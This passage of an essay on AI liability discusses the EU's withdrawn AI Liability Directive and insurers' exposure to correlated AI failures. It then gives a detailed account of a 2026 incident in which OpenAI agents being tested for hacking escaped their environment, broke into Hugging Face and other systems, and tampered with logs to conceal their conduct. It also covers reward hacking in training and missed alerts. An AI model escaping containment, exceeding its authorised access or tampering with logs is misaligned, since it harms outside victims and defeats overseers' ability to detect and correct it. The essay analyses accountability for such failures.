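In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The withdrawal matters most for harms outside the product rules. Suppose an applicant loses the chance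 of a job because a rival manipulated the system that ranks candidates. The applicant has suffered no injury or property damage, so they have to rely mainly on national law and may have to prove fault with little access to the evidence.

### What insurers can and can't do

Insurance helps when a company can't pay, because the insurer has the money. It can also encourage better security, but only if the premium depends on how secure the company is. An employer that pays the same premium with or without confirmation gains little by spending €2,200 on it. A €5,000 discount for employers that require confirmation would change that.

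Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use the same assistant, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing €500,000. If it charges each company €10,000 a year, it collects €10 million, twice the expected claims. But if the risk comes from one flaw they all share, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €500 million in the remaining year, which is equal to 50 years of premiums.

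Partly for this reason, some large US insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI from certain business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. An employer therefore can't assume that its ordinary policy would pay for the leaked letter. Insurers also have little past data on how often agents fail, so they may charge careful and careless companies much the same.

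### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented case so far of a company having to answer for agents that its defences failed to contain, although it was not a prompt injection, because no outsider had tricked the agents.

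Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had already gone to the police, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes what came next. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal OpenAI tool raised an alert. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, having not known for most of that week that it owed an explanation.

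Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, because the state laws on AI incidents cover only far more serious harm. Its review was also voluntary at first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company's own Safety and Security Committee would oversee it. OpenAI (2026) then brought in the security company CrowdStrike, as well as METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, which were to publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. Their involvement made the account more credible, but OpenAI had chosen the reviewers itself, and they had no power to impose consequences.

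According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted in its technical report of 26 August that an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. It also admitted that an alert on 27 June had not stopped the tests and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had entered other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

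CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also found its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The company's existing automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These findings make it harder to blame the model alone, because people decided to run the tests without those protections.

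*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from METR's president, Chris Painter, that the AI agents had spent days concealing their cheating, in part by trying to tamper with logs. Investigators could still establish that about 700 of some 10,000 agents took part in compromising Hugging Face. Logs that an agent can't change are therefore worth having even if no outside attacker is involved.

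OpenAI's account was voluntary at first, but public officials gradually made it compulsory. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena, reported on the 24th (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). California's attorney general also opened one that month and had served a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

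A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear. The senators got much of their information from Painter instead. In Bovens's terms, the hearing had a forum and someone who could explain what happened, but the actor who had to justify it was absent.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under this approach, nobody has to predict which defences will work. But it works only if victims can win in court, and the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when agents act on their own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that agents could do things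 that would be crimes if a human did them, and nobody would be liable.

Lawsuits are also a weak response to a near miss. Booth describes the immediate consequences for Hugging Face as limited, so any damages might be small compared with the harm the same failure could do in a hospital or a power grid. A company that expects to pay only for harm that occurs has little reason to worry about near misses, and after a disaster it may not be able to pay. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. This goes further than relying on lawsuits, although the warning does not create a statutory duty.

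ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. Both would help other potential victims, whom a court would not normally consider when calculating damages for one company.

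On 29 September the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the first lawsuit, under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages either. The group argued that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

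Members of Congress have proposed two standards of liability for developers. A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard that resembles negligence. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them responsible even if they took reasonable care, which is strict liability. At the Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

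The choice between them matters less if the breach was easy to prevent. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, McKinney and Python (2026) argue that long-established security practices could have prevented this breach and similar ones, including one involving the Australian healthcare system's website. They add that developers did not monitor their tests properly and so discovered most of these incidents long afterwards. If they are right, a court has the standard of care that Siva Kumar and colleagues could not find in 2018, at least for containing and monitoring an agent during a test.

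An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. That may be true, so not every escape should be treated as negligence. But it hardly excuses continuing a test after two warnings, because acting on them did not require a perfect defence. Negligence therefore seems an adequate standard for this breach, provided the victim can get the internal records. Strict liability would matter more for an escape that came without warning.

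In mid-November, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reported on a California lawsuit over the breach. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI must pay anyone or change how it tests its agents.
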